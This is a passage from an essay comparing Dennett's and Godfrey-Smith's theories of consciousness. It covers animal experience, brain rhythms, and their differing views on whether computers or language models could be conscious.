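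Our version includes ourselves. Dennett wrote that we don't perceive the machinery in our brains and "have to settle for an interpreted, digested version". He thought we had this version because we communicate. People who tell each other what they want and intend, and sometimes hide it, need a rough summary of their own states that they can put into words.

Language and culture then changed the mind further. A person who can talk to others can also ask herself a question, rehearse an answer and criticise it. In 1991 Dennett compared human consciousness to software that culture installs on a brain evolved for other purposes. In 2017 he still held that it differs from the consciousness of all other animals because cultural evolution has filled our brains with words and other tools for thinking.

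Godfrey-Smith agrees with part of this. *Synthetic Philosophy* (Schliesser 2019) compares Dennett's 2017 book with *Other Minds* and cites a passage where Godfrey-Smith says that, both when nervous systems evolved and when people began to think in words, "a means of communication between organisms became a means of communication within them." So both men regard inner speech as a social tool turned inward, but they differ over how much experience there was before it.

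### Whether Dennett denied consciousness

According to Scientific American's *An Epitaph for Daniel Dennett, Philosopher of Consciousness* (2024), Dennett's defining idea was that consciousness is nothing more than an illusion. Many readers took him to mean that nobody is conscious, which seems absurd, since having an illusion is itself a conscious experience.

Nagel saw that Dennett could avoid this contradiction by denying that we are authorities on our own minds, but he thought this gave up too much. When Nagel looks at the American flag, it seems to him that there are red stripes in his visual field. On his reading, Dennett treats those stripes as the content of a false belief, no more real than the Santa Claus a child believes in. Nagel replied with a line from the Marx Brothers: "Who are you going to believe, me or your own eyes?"

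In his essay "Quining Qualia" (1988), Dennett rejected qualia but wrote that he did not deny the reality of conscious experience. By qualia he meant properties of experience that are impossible to put into words, independent of everything else, private, and known directly and with certainty by the person who has them. He accepted that people see flags and suffer pain, and that things seem a certain way to them. But he rejected the explanation that a red flag seems red because something with a special inner redness appears in the mind. He thought the brain detects the red of the flag, and that this leads us to name the colour, remember it, react to it, and believe that we have an inner redness as well.

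Dennett's use of the word "illusion" caused much of the confusion about his view. A folder on a computer screen gives a false idea of the machine's insides, but the file exists. Dennett said the same of the things in our simplified world, which he called "not mere fictions but different versions of what actually exists: real patterns".

Dennett denied consciousness only in Nagel's sense, as experience that no description of the brain could fully capture, so the charge that he denied it altogether is wrong. Nagel's main support is that such experience is "glaringly obvious", but this can't settle the matter, because it would seem just as obvious if Dennett were right. Dennett still needed to explain how brains come to make this mistake, and his desktop analogy gives only a hint of an explanation. A desktop has a user sitting in front of it, whereas the brain's "user" can only be other processes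 that act on the simplified version. Dennett accepted this, but he never explained in detail why those processes should produce such a stubborn belief in qualia.

### From metabolism to a point of view

Godfrey-Smith starts with the simplest living things. He usually writes of "subjective experience" or "felt experience", because "consciousness" suggests something sophisticated. For example, he wonders whether squid feel pain, but doesn't regard this as asking whether they are conscious.

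The first stage is life. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith points out that a cell is very different from a machine with wheels and levers. Its working parts are a few millionths of a millimetre across and sit in water, whose molecules strike each large molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. It also has to maintain a boundary and keep itself going, and all or nearly all cells sense and respond to conditions to do so. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those of a few seconds earlier. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving, and tumbles and sets off in a random direction if they are getting worse.

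Godfrey-Smith calls a living thing like this a subject in a minimal sense, because some conditions are good or bad for it and it acts accordingly. He does not entirely dismiss the idea that all living things therefore feel something, but he prefers the view that experience requires richer sensing and action.

That kind of sensing and action came with animals. Nervous systems appeared perhaps 700 million years ago, and he thinks their first job may have been to coordinate the parts of a body. During the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, animals with legs, claws and good eyes began to hunt each other. When an animal moves around, its own movements change what it senses. If the image of a rock suddenly grows larger, either the rock is approaching or the animal is, and the animal has to keep track of what it is doing to tell which. Even the worm *C. elegans* has circuits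 that help it do this. An animal with this ability treats some events as its own doing and others as things that happen to it, which gives it a point of view in a much stronger sense than a bacterium has.

### Brain-wide patterns

In his later work Godfrey-Smith adds that nervous systems do all this not only by passing messages along fixed routes, but also through rhythms and other patterns of activity that spread across much of the brain. The nervous system of *Hydra*, a tiny relative of the jellyfish, has four separate nets of neurons and produces rhythmic activity. In worms, insects and vertebrates, researchers have found patterns that extend across the brain and change with what the animal is doing. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) takes this finding from a review by Harris Kaplan and Manuel Zimmer, and suggests that such patterns first organised movement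 and later became a base for richer sensing.

A pattern of activity that covers much of the brain can be influenced at many points, so what an animal sees, what it touches and the state of its body can all alter it at once. Godfrey-Smith thinks this matches the way experience combines many influences. He describes a driver who is thinking about tomorrow's plans and hardly notices the road. The road, the shape of the seat, the time since the last meal and the driver's mood still affect how it feels to be that driver. He calls the whole mixture an experiential profile, and treats attention as picking out one part of it.

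Godfrey-Smith named his position "the neural dynamics of subjectivity" in *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2024). It holds that felt experience occurs where evolution has shaped a nervous system into a subject, through both its network of connections and its large-scale patterns of activity. An animal doesn't need a cortex or thalamus, which are central to many other theories. Arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved complex behaviour separately and have very different brains, yet they share large-scale patterns of a kind that seems to accompany feeling in humans.

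That last link is the weakest part of the theory, and Godfrey-Smith calls much of his account speculative. The evidence that a pattern accompanies feeling comes from people, who can say what they feel, and the same pattern might have a different function in a bee. The philosopher Christian de Weerd raises a related objection, that evolutionary theories in general lack their own tools for separating felt from unfelt processes. Veit replies in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness* that evolutionary researchers can use human experiments too. They can, but the step from humans to bees remains as uncertain as before.

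### Why the gap seems so wide

Many philosophers think there is an "explanatory gap" between physical processes and felt experience, because no description of a brain seems to tell us why it should feel like anything. Godfrey-Smith thinks the gap is partly a product of how we imagine things. We can imagine being in pain, and we can imagine looking at a brain, but these are separate acts, so we can always imagine the brain without the pain. He argues that this would be so even if pain were entirely physical. In terms of probability, let M be materialism and E the fact that materialism seems false when we try this exercise. If E is equally likely whether or not M is true, it tells us nothing about M:

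P(M | E) = P(M) when P(E | M) = P(E | not-M)

The same reasoning defends Dennett against Nagel's appeal to the obvious. Both materialists explain away a strong intuition. Dennett tries to explain why we believe our experience has private inner qualities, while Godfrey-Smith tries to explain why we believe that matter couldn't produce experience. He can do that without explaining away the experience itself.

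According to *The hatching of consciousness*, a review of *Metazoa* (2020), he also objects to philosophers starting from someone gazing at a Rothko painting as the model of a conscious being. Such a person is barely doing anything, so the colour can look like a strange extra ingredient in the world. He would rather explain how an animal can have a point of view, since evolution can account for that in stages. Once it has done so, he thinks, there is no further ingredient to add. In a 2017 talk, *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, he said, "Subjective experience is the biology of subjectivity from the subject's point of view."

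A description of an animal from outside will still not feel like being the animal. Godfrey-Smith considers this difference permanent but harmless, because a description cannot put anyone in the state it describes. He also acknowledges that his theory may seem to explain more than it does, because it describes rhythms and storms, and people tend to think of anything active as alive and half-minded.

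### Feeling before language

Octopuses are a hard test for both theories because they are intelligent but only distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived more than 540 million years ago. As Godfrey-Smith describes them, octopuses have about half a billion neurons, sharp eyes and the ability to learn from reward. They tend their wounds and explore unfamiliar objects. They have no language, and no culture to shape how their brains work.

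Godfrey-Smith thinks it probably feels like something to be an octopus, and that octopus experience evolved separately from ours. In his view, feeling is much older than complex thought. His best examples are pain, thirst and shortness of breath, which intrude on our thinking and don't seem to need a model of the world. Later abilities such as language and working memory transformed experience without creating it.

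On what Godfrey-Smith calls the latecomer view, experience began instead with some sophisticated ability that few animals have. Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends a version of it. Its supporters point to experiments in which people do surprisingly complex things unconsciously. Some people with brain damage, for example, insist that they can't see an object but still reach for it accurately. If we can do so much without feeling anything, perhaps an octopus does everything that way. Godfrey-Smith answers that the people in these experiments are awake and conscious of other things at the time. We may be able to do each task unconsciously while conscious of something else, but that doesn't show that a creature could do all of them at once and feel nothing.

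Dennett doesn't belong clearly to either side. In a 1995 essay on animal consciousness, he argued that sensing and responding aren't enough for there to be something it is like to be a creature. The creature's information must also be organised in a way that gives it powers such as reflection, and he thought only humans fully achieve this organisation. Because of that essay, *Can a marker approach exclude?* lists him among those who think that an organism without the usual signs of consciousness probably isn't conscious. But he allowed that other species reach somewhat similar organisations, and in 2017 he wrote of varieties of animal consciousness. He could therefore have granted an octopus some kind of experience, though he would have objected to imagining it as human pain without the words.

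In his review of *Other Minds*, Dennett (2019) adds a note about an "even more alien form of life", the ctenophores or comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish. Their nervous systems differ from those of all other animals in their genes and chemistry, but comb jellies are far less intelligent than octopuses. Dennett also cites a 2007 paper by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who link the first experiences to learning. Neither the note nor the citation commits him to a view about whether octopuses feel anything.

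### One octopus or several

Godfrey-Smith and Dennett were closer to each other than to many of their colleagues on whether experience comes in degrees. Godfrey-Smith compares experience to life. Viruses evolve but have no metabolism, and biologists can describe them without deciding whether they are alive. Experience may likewise depend on several abilities that vary separately, whereas some philosophers think a creature either has a point of view or lacks one. He doesn't want to rank animals on one scale, so he wouldn't give an octopus a score between a crab and a dog. Dennett also rejected sudden beginnings, and Schliesser notes that he distrusted "magic bullets" that would explain the mind in one step.

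They disagreed more about how much unity experience requires. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which do a lot of sensing and partly control themselves. Dennett's 1995 essay describes a similar puzzle about snakes, some of which use one sense to strike a mouse, smell to find it afterwards and touch to locate its head. He doubted that such an animal brings its information together in the way a subject of experience must. Godfrey-Smith admits that the arms make it harder to imagine being an octopus, but thinks the animals can "pull themselves together" and act as single, attentive subjects. His theory ties experience to bringing information together, so he needs this to be true at least some of the time. If an octopus turned out to be permanently disunited, he would have to say either that it has much less experience than it appears to, or that unity matters less than he thought.

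### What nobody could report

Their deepest disagreement is about whether anything remains to explain once we have explained how things seem. Dennett thought nothing would remain, because if we could account for everything people say, believe, remember and do about their experiences, we would have explained the experiences.

The two come closest to a direct exchange on this question in a short passage of *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*. We seem to see a whole scene in rich detail, though tests show that we take in little outside the centre of our gaze. Dennett and the psychologists Michael Cohen and Nancy Kanwisher explained this by suggesting that we perceive a "gist", or summary, of the rest. Godfrey-Smith finds this sensible for a single complex scene, but he isn't sure that it differs from his own view once the gist must also include sounds, moods and tiredness.

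However, Godfrey-Smith believes there are facts about experience that the person having it may be unable to detect, whereas Dennett used colour phi to argue that there are no such facts. Godfrey-Smith thinks some of what we feel may vanish almost at once, before we can remember or report it. He also admits that he can't always tell what he is experiencing. When he seems to hear quiet music and see the letters on his screen together, his attention may be switching rapidly between the two without his noticing. He can reply to Dennett that brain activity may one day reveal what reports leave out, but Dennett would ask how anyone could check that the activity was felt without relying on reports.

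An octopus can't report whether it feels anything. Suppose a slight injury to one arm briefly changes activity across its brain, but leaves no memory and doesn't affect its behavior. Godfrey-Smith could say the octopus felt something for a moment. For Dennett, once we had described the change and its lack of further effects, there would be nothing more to find out.

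## Whether an artificial mind could be conscious

Dennett and Godfrey-Smith differed over whether an ordinary computer could be conscious if it ran the right program, though neither said that only living things could be conscious. They don't seem to have debated machine consciousness with each other. Godfrey-Smith set out his view in a talk in October 2023, six months before Dennett died, and did not mention him. Dennett used Darwinian spaces in a 2013 lecture on brains and computers, but only to discuss cells and culture.

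### Replacing a brain cell by cell

Substrate neutrality is the claim that the same mind could exist in different materials if the organisation were the same. In a well-known thought experiment supporting it, surgeons replace one of your brain cells with an electronic device that does the same job, then another, until no cells are left. You go on talking and acting as before. It would be odd if your experience faded away during this process, so experience seems to depend on organisation. Zenon Pylyshyn gave an early version of this argument, and the philosopher David Chalmers developed it in detail.

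In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Godfrey-Smith questions whether any device could do "the same job" as a brain cell. We can describe what a cell does coarsely or finely, and his simplest example of the difference is timing. Microsoft Word is the same program on a fast computer and a slow one, and functionalists have tended to think of minds this way. But the brain depends on how long processes take and which ones happen together, so a device that responds a millisecond late is similar to the cell it replaced but not exactly equivalent. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material makes no sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. He credits the philosopher Rosa Cao, who began to change his mind while sitting in on a course he taught at Harvard around 2006.

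As the surgeons continue, the small differences add up, both in the brain and in behaviour, so we can't assume that experience stays the same. Chalmers answered that brain cells are noisy and don't respond identically each time, so a device only has to stay within the cell's normal range. Godfrey-Smith replied that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so a device might match a neuron on one occasion and still drift away from it over the following months. He also more or less accepts a separate objection from the philosopher Ned Block, that even if behaviour stayed exactly the same, concluding that experience did too would assume what is in dispute.

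Chalmers's answer still has some force. A fever changes the timing of activity in the brain, but nobody thinks it turns a person into an unfeeling machine. A functionalist needs the devices to preserve only what matters for consciousness, which may not require matching the brain's timing to the millisecond. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this may be possible. He thinks his argument removes a reason to believe in substrate neutrality but doesn't show that biology matters. To argue that it does, he turns to evidence about brains.

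### Brain rhythms and new hardware

The evidence concerns the large-scale brain rhythms that are central to Godfrey-Smith's account of experience. They arise as charged particles move back and forth across cell membranes. The rhythms affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms, but he regards the two as partly distinct. He thinks engineers can reproduce the network of firing neurons in a computer much more easily than the rhythms.

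Godfrey-Smith's best evidence comes from flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at its own rate. A fly's brain activity showed the flicker of the object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but the researchers made the smaller one more attractive by activating a reward circuit in the fly's brain. The fly then became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and its brain's own faster "beta" rhythm synchronized with that object's flicker. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), Godfrey-Smith adds that brain rhythms also change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in animals as different as humans, bees and octopuses.

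Godfrey-Smith points out a weakness in the fly experiment. The researchers changed the fly's attention and measured the rhythm, but they would have to change the rhythm itself to find out whether it does anything. He cites research that comes closer to this in people, who did better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised. This suggests that the rhythm helps with memory, but it doesn't show that it produces feeling. Many neuroscientists think such rhythms are by-products, like the hum of an old computer. Block has also asked why flickering electric lights, which might disturb the rhythms, have no obvious effect on experience, and Godfrey-Smith replied that this was a good question.

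Godfrey-Smith thinks that if the rhythms do matter, programming them into a computer would not be enough, because a computer can calculate how a rhythm would behave without having that rhythm. He thinks a conscious machine would need hardware that has its own large-scale rhythms and includes something like cell membranes. It would also need a point of view, which depends on sensing and acting. Such a machine might not be fully alive, and it might not have to be made of the same materials as an animal.

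He holds this view cautiously, calling it a hypothesis "likely to contain at least some truth", and in 2023 he said that a suitable machine "may well be something we could build". The magazine IAI News published his 2026 article as *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, with an introduction suggesting that perhaps "only living brains can truly be conscious", which is stronger than anything in his own text. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, lists him among those who think AI consciousness is a distant prospect if it is possible at all. This fairly describes his view of ordinary computers, but he thinks that lab-grown brain tissue, and machines that combine such tissue with electronics, may raise practical problems quite soon.

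### Dennett's conscious robots

Dennett thought the best reason to believe in conscious robots was that we are conscious and are "a sort of robot ourselves". In *Consciousness Explained*, he wrote that a robot with a silicon brain and suitable programming "would be conscious, would have a self" (quoted in Internet Infidels' *Sentience not explained*).

In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994), Dennett expected cost to be the main obstacle to building a conscious robot. He pointed out that nobody will ever build a gall bladder atom by atom either, though it is only a collection of atoms. He conceded that brain processes might be so fast and compact that no other material could reproduce them. But he regarded this as an engineering problem, and thought roboticists should use organic parts if they needed them. He also expected simpler parts to work in many places, just as an artificial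 heart valve works despite being much simpler than a real one.

*Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2000) contains Dennett's clearest defence of functionalism, which he summed up as "Matter matters only because of what matter can do." Early researchers in artificial intelligence had added the assumptions that the brain's anatomy and chemistry didn't matter. Dennett thought these assumptions had held up badly, because scientists had learned that the brain's wiring, its chemical messengers and the fine timing of neurons' firing all mattered. But he said they mattered only because of what they did, so the discoveries supported functionalism.

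Dennett later changed his mind about neurons. In 1978 he had explained the mind as a committee of simple agents, each made of still simpler ones, down to parts so stupid that a machine could replace them. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he wrote that neurons are "profoundly unlike computer components". A computer supplies power to all its circuits, so none of them risks running out, but he now thought that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and for influence over one another.

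Dennett developed this idea in his 2013 Oxford lecture, transcribed as *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*. He suggested that neurons may still have some of the talents of their free-living ancestors. He described experiments in which researchers stitched two of a monkey's fingers together for a few weeks. The brain area that represented the fingers shrank, and some of its connections took on other work. Dennett explained that neurons without work die, so they go looking for it.

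A critic in *Multiple drafts* objects that Dennett confuses what neurons do as living cells with what they do as parts of a brain, which is to send signals. But if Dennett is right about the monkeys, the two are hard to separate, because the cells' efforts to survive change which signals they send. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) note that Dennett used to explain a mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler jobs. If neurons have aims of their own, they argue, an account built up from them may not arrive at the same jobs.

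Dennett remained a functionalist because he regarded competition as another form of organisation. He compared the brain to a stock exchange, where traders compete for money but the whole system processes information, and where computers can replace the traders. In 2008 he still insisted that a machine could replace a neuron. He thought computers don't care about anything because nothing inside them is at risk, but he saw no reason why a system made of silicon should be less able to care than one made of organic molecules.

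### Tools and counterfeit people

Dennett thought conscious machines were possible, but he didn't want anyone to build them. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he argued that we should be "making tools, not colleagues". He had once asked students to design a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, which is difficult because a promise means little from someone with nothing to lose. Prison would hardly bother a robot, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. He added that if people could restore themselves from a weekly backup, they could dive off a bridge on Saturday and be back on Sunday with no memory of it.

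He also wanted the law to treat AI systems as dangerous equipment. Operators would need a licence, and to get one they would have to find the gaps and weaknesses in a system. He called humanlike touches in AI systems "false advertising". He thought the systems of the time weren't agents because they couldn't respond to reasons. His main example was IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so he might not have said the same about later systems.

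In May 2023 Dennett published a much angrier essay in The Atlantic, "The Problem With Counterfeit People". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling AI systems that pass for people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and proposing to outlaw both making them and passing them on. Wadler (2023) reproduces his argument in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* that democracy depends on the informed consent of citizens, and that whoever controls fake people can control citizens' attention by playing on their fears. This argument does not depend on whether the systems feel anything. In 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus repeated the call for such a law in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

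Dennett had once sounded more relaxed. In *Dawkins convinced by the ghosts in the machine* (2026), the journalist Andrew Brown recalls him predicting in 2004 that people would come to say, "Of course computers are conscious. They're good company", and that this would settle the matter. Brown thinks Dennett later regretted it. Brown was responding to an essay by Richard Dawkins, a friend of Dennett's, who had discussed his unpublished novel with Anthropic's AI model Claude and become convinced that it was conscious.

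Dennett's theory gives Dawkins only limited support. Dennett rejected the idea of a "zombie" that is objectively indistinguishable from a conscious person yet isn't conscious. But a few days of impressive conversation are a much weaker test than objective indistinguishability, and Dennett had warned for years that even clever people fall for simple tricks in chatbots.

### Which details count

Godfrey-Smith and Dennett agreed that consciousness depends on what a system does. Godfrey-Smith calls his position biological naturalism, but he says it does not imply that two systems could differ in consciousness while doing exactly the same things, inside and out. Dennett accepted that any detail of the brain might matter if it had a function. They disagreed about how much detail belongs in a description of what the brain does.

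Dennett looked for the most general description that would still explain an ability. A heart is a pump, so anything that pumps blood without damaging it can do the job. He thought a mind was a control system and that what mattered was how it took in information and guided action. Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine may also have to reproduce the brain's physical activity, even if a simpler mechanism would lead to much the same behaviour.

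Three cases show where this matters. Only some of the verdicts come from the men themselves.

| Machine | Godfrey-Smith | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| A language model on ordinary chips | Not a good candidate, since it lacks both a point of view and the rhythms (stated) | Probably not conscious, but not because of the chips (inferred) |
| A robot with good senses and brain-like rhythms in its hardware | A serious candidate (stated in general terms) | Conscious if the rhythms help give it the right abilities (inferred) |
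| The same robot, with an ordinary computer that only simulates the rhythms | Probably not conscious (inferred) | As good a candidate as the previous robot (inferred) |

On Dennett's theory, whether a language model is conscious would depend on whether anything inside it gains the kind of influence he compared to fame. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, recalls that Dennett considered chatbots impostors without inner lives. But his theory does not rule out a later language model having the right organisation for consciousness.

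In the third case, Dennett would treat consciousness like arithmetic, because a computer that simulates addition really adds, while Godfrey-Smith would treat it more like pumping, because a simulated heart moves no blood. Which comparison is better depends on what the rhythms contribute to experience, which we can't determine from existing experiments.

### The debate since 2025

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) separates two kinds of biological naturalism. Some supporters think computers will never be able to do something important that conscious animals do. Others think computers might do it all and still feel nothing. He places Godfrey-Smith in the first group. But Godfrey-Smith suggests in his own 2026 article that biology may make only a fine-grained difference to intelligence and a big difference to feeling, which puts him closer to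 the second group.

Suppose the rhythms matter because they direct attention and combine what an animal sees and hears. Schwitzgebel points out that computers are fast enough to approximate many processes that work quite differently in the brain, so they might be able to do these things without rhythms. If Godfrey-Smith says that such a computer would still feel nothing, he separates feeling from these abilities. But his evidence that rhythms matter to feeling is largely that they accompany attention, sleep and wakefulness, and that evidence becomes weaker the less feeling has to do with such abilities.

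Schwitzgebel also argues that intelligent aliens made of many different materials have probably evolved elsewhere, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only those built like us were conscious. Godfrey-Smith can accept conscious aliens with a different chemistry, but he would find it harder to explain why aliens as clever and sociable as we are would feel nothing if they lacked large-scale rhythms.

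A good biological reply to Dennett starts from his own concessions. He admitted that researchers had repeatedly left out details of the brain and then had to put them back. In 2013 he also discussed the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who argued that AI researchers were wrong to leave energy and self-repair for later. A chess program gets its power from a wall socket, but a cell has to keep itself going, and Deacon thought a design that ignored this would be the wrong kind of design. Dennett disagreed, but called Deacon the most thought-provoking critic he had met lately. If what a neuron does for the mind depends on its having to keep itself alive, ordinary computers could be incapable of consciousness even if functionalism is true.

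The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the most developed recent case of this kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He ties consciousness more closely to life than Godfrey-Smith does, though according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth allows that an AI system might be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive".

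Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* describes a symposium that Tufts held in Dennett's honour in October 2025. Seth, one of the speakers, pointed out that almost nobody thinks AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it works in much the same way as a chatbot. He suggested that chatbots seem conscious to us because of their language. Scheutz added that language models have no self-sustaining activity, which he considers necessary for awareness. But Seth accepted that functionalism might be right. Chalmers thought that current language models were most likely not conscious, but saw a significant chance of conscious ones within five or ten years.

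The AlphaFold comparison is a good warning against trusting our reactions to fluent speech. It doesn't refute Dennett, who could say that two systems built on similar principles may still be organised to do very different things. He could also answer Deacon and Seth by proposing a machine that has to find its own energy and repair itself, with parts that compete to survive. Such a machine would have something to lose, which he thought a robot needed before it could make a credible promise, though he would not have wanted anyone to build it.

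Better experiments on brain rhythms could narrow the disagreement. If changing a rhythm reliably changed what people noticed, remembered or said they felt, Dennett could accept that the rhythm had a function in consciousness. He would still expect a computer that performed the same function in another way to be conscious. Godfrey-Smith would not, and a report from the computer that it felt something would not be enough to convince him.
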